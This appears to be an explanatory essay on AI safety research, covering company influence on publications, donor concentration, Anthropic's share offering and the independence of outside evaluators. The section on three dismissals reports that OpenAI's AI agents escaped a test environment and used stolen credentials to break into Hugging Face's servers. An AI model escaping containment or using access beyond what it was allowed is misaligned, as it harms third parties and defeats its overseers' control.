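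Those limits also match an older habit among safety researchers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that researchers often describe their field as one about catastrophic risks from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. They prefer to define it as any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. If companies had adopted that definition, their frameworks would have needed more than thresholds.

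The companies' use of thresholds looks mostly like a selection effect, not something they invented to suit themselves. The main proponents had worried about extreme risks before any company employed them, METR was a nonprofit, and the government institutes also chose to test for dangerous abilities. Later changes to the frameworks are better evidence of a company's influence. OpenAI's first version tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with it through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both changes (there is no agreed test for dangerous persuasion, for example), but it could make each one on its own.

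### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure how company research differs from university research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Many papers had authors from several institutions, so they divided the credit. A paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI, for example, counted as half a paper for the company.

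The companies' safety work increasingly focused on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing and evaluation. Both mostly take place before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias, but companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12% for universities. Company papers of all kinds were also cited more, an average of 78 times compared with 22, so the companies' choice of subjects probably affected what other researchers worked on.

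Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where people already use AI and could be harmed. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of these areas. The table gives rates as well as their counts because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
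|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies and universities differ more in some areas than in the overall figures of 4% and 6%. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and customers notice and complain about invented facts. They wrote about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate, and the people it harms are often not customers. In the other areas, apart from medicine and finance, the difference is small. This fits the view that companies study the harms that also damage their products, although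 there are so few papers that a handful more could change most of these rates.

The universities' own figure is low. One reason may be that only the companies have records of how millions of people use their products. Another is a preference for certain methods, such as benchmarks. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 70% of them academics, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that the field needed more research on people, but they lacked time, money and participants, and technical researchers valued such research less than others did. A computer scientist who moved from a company to a university would probably still prefer benchmarks.

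The study by Strauss and colleagues has several weaknesses, some of which make company research look narrower than it is:

- They left out system cards, in which companies report tests for problems such as persuasion and invented facts.
- They counted only published work. Companies may study misuse of their products without telling anyone, and Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it wanted to keep results from competitors.
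- They used one of OpenAI's models, o3-mini, to sort the papers from titles and abstracts, and 92 abstracts were missing.
- They did not collect papers from Meta's website.
- Their keywords were narrow. The medical search looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing patients.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk. Their counts fit both explanations but cannot distinguish between them, because the study did not follow individual researchers from one employer to another. Their funders included the Omidyar Network, which had also paid for much of the research on present harms. That is no reason to reject the counts, but a donor with different interests might have paid for a study of what universities neglect.

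### Wrong answers and missing questions

Medicine has much better evidence on how company funding affects research. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical studies, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. At that first rate, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

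Cochrane's reviewers were fairly confident about the first ratio, which probably lies between 1.17 and 1.37. They could say very little about whether sponsors played down side effects, because the estimate of 1.37 came from only four papers and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment. Part of the gap may arise because companies pay to test the drugs they expect to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, which better drugs cannot explain. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can tilt a study, from how it frames the question to which results it reports.

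These ratios describe bias in results, in which a sponsored group more often gets the answer its sponsor wants than another group asking the same question. Strauss and colleagues measured differences in topics, which can be skewed even when every result is true. A company could, for example, publish a hundred flawless papers on alignment and none on medical advice. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 is therefore not an estimate of how far AI companies' findings mislead. That estimate would require many cases in which a company and an independent group tested the same model for the same danger.

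The two biases also need different remedies. Medical researchers are asked to register trials in advance so that they can't quietly drop unwelcome results. Registering safety tests would help in the same way, but it would not make anyone study a neglected subject. Research on neglected subjects requires outside funding or access to data. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers records of how the companies' AI systems behave in use, with legal protection for both groups.

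Medicine is also a useful guide to how much company funding skews research. After decades of trials under strong commercial pressure, the measured tilt toward sponsors is moderate, and many sponsored studies still reported that a product did not work. It would be surprising if company money had no effect on AI safety papers, or if it turned all of them into propaganda.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints. He gave three reasons and said he could not rank them. So many people at OpenAI now reviewed its publications that he could not write about everything he thought important. He wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. And he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought the company needed to do.

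Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought it reasonable for a company to have some. He still recommended working there, particularly on safety and security, but thought policy research was more often better done outside. He also thought policymakers dismissed warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype when they came from the industry. Working at a company therefore kept researchers well informed but made them less credible to some of the people they most wanted to persuade.

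He planned to study subjects such as the regulation of advanced AI, its economic effects and the control of computing hardware, all of which his teams at OpenAI had worked on. This suggests the company did little to change what he thought worth studying. It limited what he could say about these subjects in public, which his list of subjects does not show.

After he left, OpenAI moved his team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest among other teams. In May it had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people, according to Fortune (2024). Obsolete's *End of an Era* cites a report that more than half of the employees who focused on the safety of very advanced AI had left within a few months that year. Universities can close institutes too, but Oxford took several years to close one. A company can reassign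 a team at once, possibly leaving nobody responsible for the questions it was studying.

Business Insider reported that Brundage had also mentioned a feeling within OpenAI that "speaking up has big costs", which only some people could bear. As a senior figure leaving on good terms, he could say so more easily than most.

### Three dismissals

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang, who managed safety programmes, had earlier led a team at Britain's AI Security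 Institute.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI gave no further details publicly. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect it with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

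The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. According to her, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

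In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking to the press. A news site had reported that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor, meaning that people could learn less from the reasoning a model writes as it works. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and the three wrote that the article had damaged this effort. They added that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed that senior people supported him.

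Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence, and the three have an interest in their own version. OpenAI needs rules about what its safety staff can tell outsiders, because Anthropic, Google and other rivals would like to know what they know. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still drafting its policies for the investigation while it was going on. If so, the staff had to judge for themselves how much an outside investigator should see, without knowing whether the company would later agree.

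This dispute was about conversations, whereas Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru began over a paper. Outside evaluators depend on employees who know where to look and will explain what they find, so a company that punishes such conversations too readily can weaken an outside inspection even if it never refuses one. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to restrict METR's work. They asked the company to honour Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and to write down how staff may work with them.

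They also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but their only evidence was their own impressions. There is some evidence against this, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI. But signing a petition with hundreds of others is safer than taking a concern to an outside investigator alone. Biotechnology companies that promised their ethics advisers the right to criticise the company in public gave those advisers more protection than most employees have.

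California's 2025 law bars AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager who can act on it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports.

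## Donations from AI company wealth, 2025 to 2026

METR depends on company staff to tell it what to look for and on donors to pay its researchers. Most nonprofits that test, study or criticise frontier AI companies also depend on donors. Until 2025 the largest donor by far was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune. In 2026 shares in the AI companies became a second major source of money, and some of the most likely recipients are organisations that assess those companies.

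### How much comes from one donor

Estimates from mid-2026, based on grant databases, job adverts and donors' own announcements, give a rough picture of who pays for AI safety work.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 73% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
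| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Smaller funds together | About $25 million | 5% | About $60 million | 3% |
| All | About $550 million | | About $1.8 billion | |

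Coefficient Giving's share thus falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half, but the second figure depends on a guess that it will give $1 billion to AI in 2026. That would be a very large jump, since it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes combined in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026. He hoped it would, but he preferred to use his staff's time to create organisations that could spend much more later. If AI giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts held, Coefficient's share would be about a third.

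The totals also count a small amount of money twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own, and another fund in the list passes some of its grants through a third fund. A bigger problem is that the table covers technical research as well as governance. Berger put Coefficient's technical safety grants at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The 2025 grants are about two-fifths of the $400 million, and the rest must cover courses and career grants as well as policy research. The OpenAI Foundation's estimate includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. But the $400 million omits any grants that Coefficient did not publish.

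The list also leaves out donors such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which fund research on the harms AI is already causing. Coefficient's share is therefore a share of funding for the safety side of the field, which includes most of the governance institutes and fellowships that grew out of Oxford and Washington.

### "What will Coefficient Giving think?"

Coefficient Giving agrees that it has too much weight. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which it published shortly before changing its name, acknowledged that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the money and asked other donors to correct the two funders' "blind spots". For example, Coefficient Giving had been slow to act on its own belief that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was trying to catch up in 2025. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities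 Fund had moved earlier.

The same post says that Good Ventures might turn down some conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy, which is unusually direct evidence of selection. Coefficient also estimated that it could usually offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures was making. If so, some of the best projects were short of money because of one family's limits, not because the field lacked money. But Coefficient was looking for donors when it made the estimate, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound good.

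Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also wanted only a minority of their income to come from any single source. A policy group's donors affect whom it can persuade, so a right-of-centre group benefits from donors whom politicians recognise as right-of-centre, and a group working in Brussels benefits from European donors. Limiting one donor's share can also limit growth. If a group lets Good Ventures supply at most half its budget and has reached that limit, it must raise a dollar elsewhere for each additional dollar it accepts from Good Ventures.

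A dominant donor can affect nonprofits' plans without giving instructions. An adviser to wealthy donors has recalled strategy meetings in which nonprofit staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The adviser works mainly on global health, so these staff may have had nothing to do with AI. The adviser also runs a fund that would benefit if donors spread their money more widely. If staff at AI groups do the same, grant records would not show this influence, because the staff would drop ideas before anyone applied for money.

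This adviser favours a second funder of Coefficient's size over a Coefficient twice as big. A grantee's survival would then no longer depend on one programme officer's questionable judgement. Grantees would be less exposed to a scandal at one donor, a risk they discovered when FTX collapsed in 2022. Separate organisations are also more likely to disagree than colleagues in one office. However, a new foundation would at first make worse grants than an experienced one, and might hire Coefficient's staff or people with the same opinions. Having more independent donors also makes it more likely that one will fund a harmful project the others have rejected.

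That last objection is serious in AI safety, but it applies more to having dozens of donors than to having two or three. The early bioethics centres had such a mix of funders. Hastings won grants from private donors and a federal agency in its first year, and its backers did not all want the same thing. It is unclear whether a second large donor in AI governance would differ from the first in the ways that matter, since the people now rich enough to become one mostly made their money at AI companies.

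### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, in the largest share offering on record. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Early in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same promise at $37.8 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which could gain or lose standing from the new donations.

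Even a small part of this money would change the field. If the founders spent the $112 billion evenly over twenty years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all the donors in the table gave in total in 2025.

Anthropic itself has committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the value rose 50% above the baseline, the fund could own 7% of the company, and its holding would be worth slightly more than double what 5% was worth at the baseline. At the offer price, 5% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding would be worth about $56 billion.

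The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics. It has said less about what the fund will support, and its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic could spend the whole sum without giving anything to AI governance research. If it did fund such research, the recipients would depend on money from a subsidiary of a company they might want to criticise.

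Employees other than the founders also own a great deal of Anthropic stock. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that the company's 5,300 employees together hold $232 billion. They could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later dates set in the prospectus. Up to 303 million shares can be sold from 15 December and as many again from 5 January, then 353 million from each of two later dates, and about 1.7 billion soon after the company reports its 2026 results. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring, so nonprofits will receive little of this wealth before 2027. Anthropic also contributes its own shares when employees donate theirs to charity.

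OpenAI's staff had a smaller opportunity to donate a year earlier. According to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025), the company agreed in November 2025 to let current and former employees donate eligible shares, after years of not allowing it, which many had complained about.

Donors who make promises this large often give less than they pledged. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Three senior people at Anthropic, and probably many of its other staff, have signed a separate public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, but it is not legally binding. Much of the money may also go to malaria nets or animal welfare, which effective altruists have long supported, rather than to AI governance. All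 the sums above depend on the share price, which has changed a great deal since the offering.

### When the donor owns the company under test

An evaluator that takes money from a company's founders has a conflict of interest, even if the founders plan to give most of their wealth away. Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of shares, has promised to give away 80% of them, and donates $5 million to a group that tests the company's models. If the group reports a serious danger and the share price falls by 5%, the founder's shares lose $1 billion in value, $800 million of which would have gone to charity. Even a founder who wants nothing for themselves therefore has a reason to prefer a milder report, as does any nonprofit that hopes to receive some of the shares.

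Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month before the offering, says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator that expects large gifts from the company's shareholders could comply with the rule about shares, but whether it depended financially on the company would be open to interpretation.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the February 2026 revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which recommends that companies have outside bodies review their safety claims and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. On the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky acknowledged that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could therefore become a major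 source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing, but he did not say that the nonprofits should refuse the money.

They have answered the question differently, as Transformer found by asking them and reading their policies.

| Organisation | Work | Money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk reports | Refuses money from companies, and now also from their employees |
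| Epoch AI | Collects data on AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and, in some cases, campaigning | Had published no policy on gifts from company staff by March 2026 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Pays for reporting on AI | Refuses both |

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. Its founder once wrote in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it worked with on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter. By August its donation page ruled out gifts "made by or at the direction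 of frontier AI company employees". Under this rule, METR gives up more potential donations each time an AI company's value rises, because more of its natural supporters become rich employees whose money it cannot take.

METR lists donors including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also lists pooled funds, including Longview's, which combine gifts from many people. An Anthropic employee who gives to a pool does not direct the money to METR, so the rule might not catch it unless the fund keeps such gifts separate, which only its managers would know.

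Rules on donations do not remove other ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts company staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and credits METR with candour, but concludes that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. Professional rules would normally stop an accountant from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. Anthropic also grants METR its access and can withdraw it.

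Banking and nuclear power have dealt with this conflict of interest by having governments appoint the inspectors. Anthropic has paid the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is large enough to lose one client without much trouble, whereas METR could not easily lose a major donor. But METR's staff know more about how frontier models fail, and expertise comes first on Anthropic's list of what evaluators need. The people with the most expertise usually acquired it in or near the AI companies.

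The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent testing. Joe Bak-Coleman, who has criticised the forum on his blog, thinks the conditions allow almost any conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says that the employment check misses people who left a company recently, once consulted for it or have a job offer from it, and that a donor may keep a stake in an AI company without disclosing it. In his example, a man leaves a company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation group with money from a charity run by their father, an investor in the company. The company offers him a job at four times his salary while he is testing its model.

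No known evaluator is in that position, but the donor problem already exists. According to a spokesperson, Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit's name is not public. As with the founder in the example above, moving the shares to charity removes the personal gain, but the charity is still worth more when Anthropic does well.

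Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the careers of people behind the forum, including Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at CSET and directed the AI programme at Longview. These jobs were all within one network of donors and employers, but they are weaker evidence that Guidelight will be lenient, since another of its founders, Steven Adler, is among Anthropic's harshest critics.

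### What informed donors can see

The strongest argument for these donors is their record of paying for work when few others would. Berger points out that Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project run by people connected with a Stanford student initiative, who thought software engineers needed a summer course in AI safety. The course began with five fellows and became the MATS programme, which now trains about 100 researchers at a time. Coefficient also supports Epoch AI, arguing that companies have little commercial reason to publish good data on how fast AI is advancing. A foundation whose board knew nothing about AI would probably have turned all of this down.

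The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, who has sharply criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that Anthropic's staff know their own industry better than anyone and that he would be "very enthusiastic" if they spent their money on improving it. Soskis thinks that a sense of "extreme peril" should also make them give sooner than earlier industrialists did. Rockefeller and Carnegie set up their foundations late in life, whereas Anthropic's employees could fund research on a model in the same year that they helped to build it.

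Company money did not create the worry about catastrophe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the figures are too high for that to fully explain them.

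This is good evidence against the charge that donors invented the problem, but much weaker evidence about which solutions they will choose. Thousands of researchers may agree that AI is dangerous but disagree over whether to make it safer while building it, regulate it tightly or stop building it. Most donors who work at Anthropic chose the first option when they took the job. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". He may be right that these are the measures companies will adopt, but they also cost his employer the least.

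Transformer expects the new money to go mostly to alignment research, model testing and practical policy proposals, with little for groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A simpler explanation is that Coefficient's staff disagree with her. Coefficient would refuse the grants in either case, so its grant records cannot show which explanation is right. Critics within effective altruism also say that research charities will soon have more money than they can use, while lobbying groups, which cannot receive tax-deductible gifts from American donors, remain short of it.

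Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and by early 2026 Anthropic employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four such politicians. So some donors from AI companies do support regulation, though the rules they favor would let Anthropic keep building AI.

### The safety movement divides

By the time of the share offering, some of the people who might have expected Anthropic's support had turned against it. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and using a reputation for safety to win investors, staff and favourable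 regulation. It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories are hard to place on either side of the old quarrel between safety and ethics. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Rumman Chowdhury, from the ethics side, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who advocates developing AI as fast as possible. They agree on little except that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents this breadth as the statement's strength, but it also means that the signatures do not show support for any particular policy.

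On the day of the offering, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adler as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Most of Anthropic's early staff had come from that community, but the company has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its original culture.

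Anthropic responds that a careful company needs to compete among the leading AI developers. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that AI could be both safe and commercially successful, and to make rivals compete on safety. At the Nasdaq, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over each system and not to bend to business or political pressure.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School explained to NPR why that promise may be hard to keep. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and is meant to protect the company's mission. The seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. In a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could therefore vote together to dissolve the trust. The value of their promised gifts depends on the share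 price, so the pledge does not ensure their neutrality in such a vote, though it makes them look trustworthy to nonprofits.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, takes a position between the two camps. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he says the company has a fairly strong but still inadequate safety culture. He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe careful engineering can make AI safe, and bad to those who believe the problem is much harder. People disagreed about this before the money arrived.

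The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were among the groups with no published rule against gifts from AI company staff. Yet the center organised the statement against Anthropic, whose staff could give the most, and the institute's president signed it. The lack of a conflict-of-interest policy is therefore poor evidence that a group has been captured. If donors from Anthropic give nothing to either group in 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they were punishing criticism or funding groups they already agreed with.
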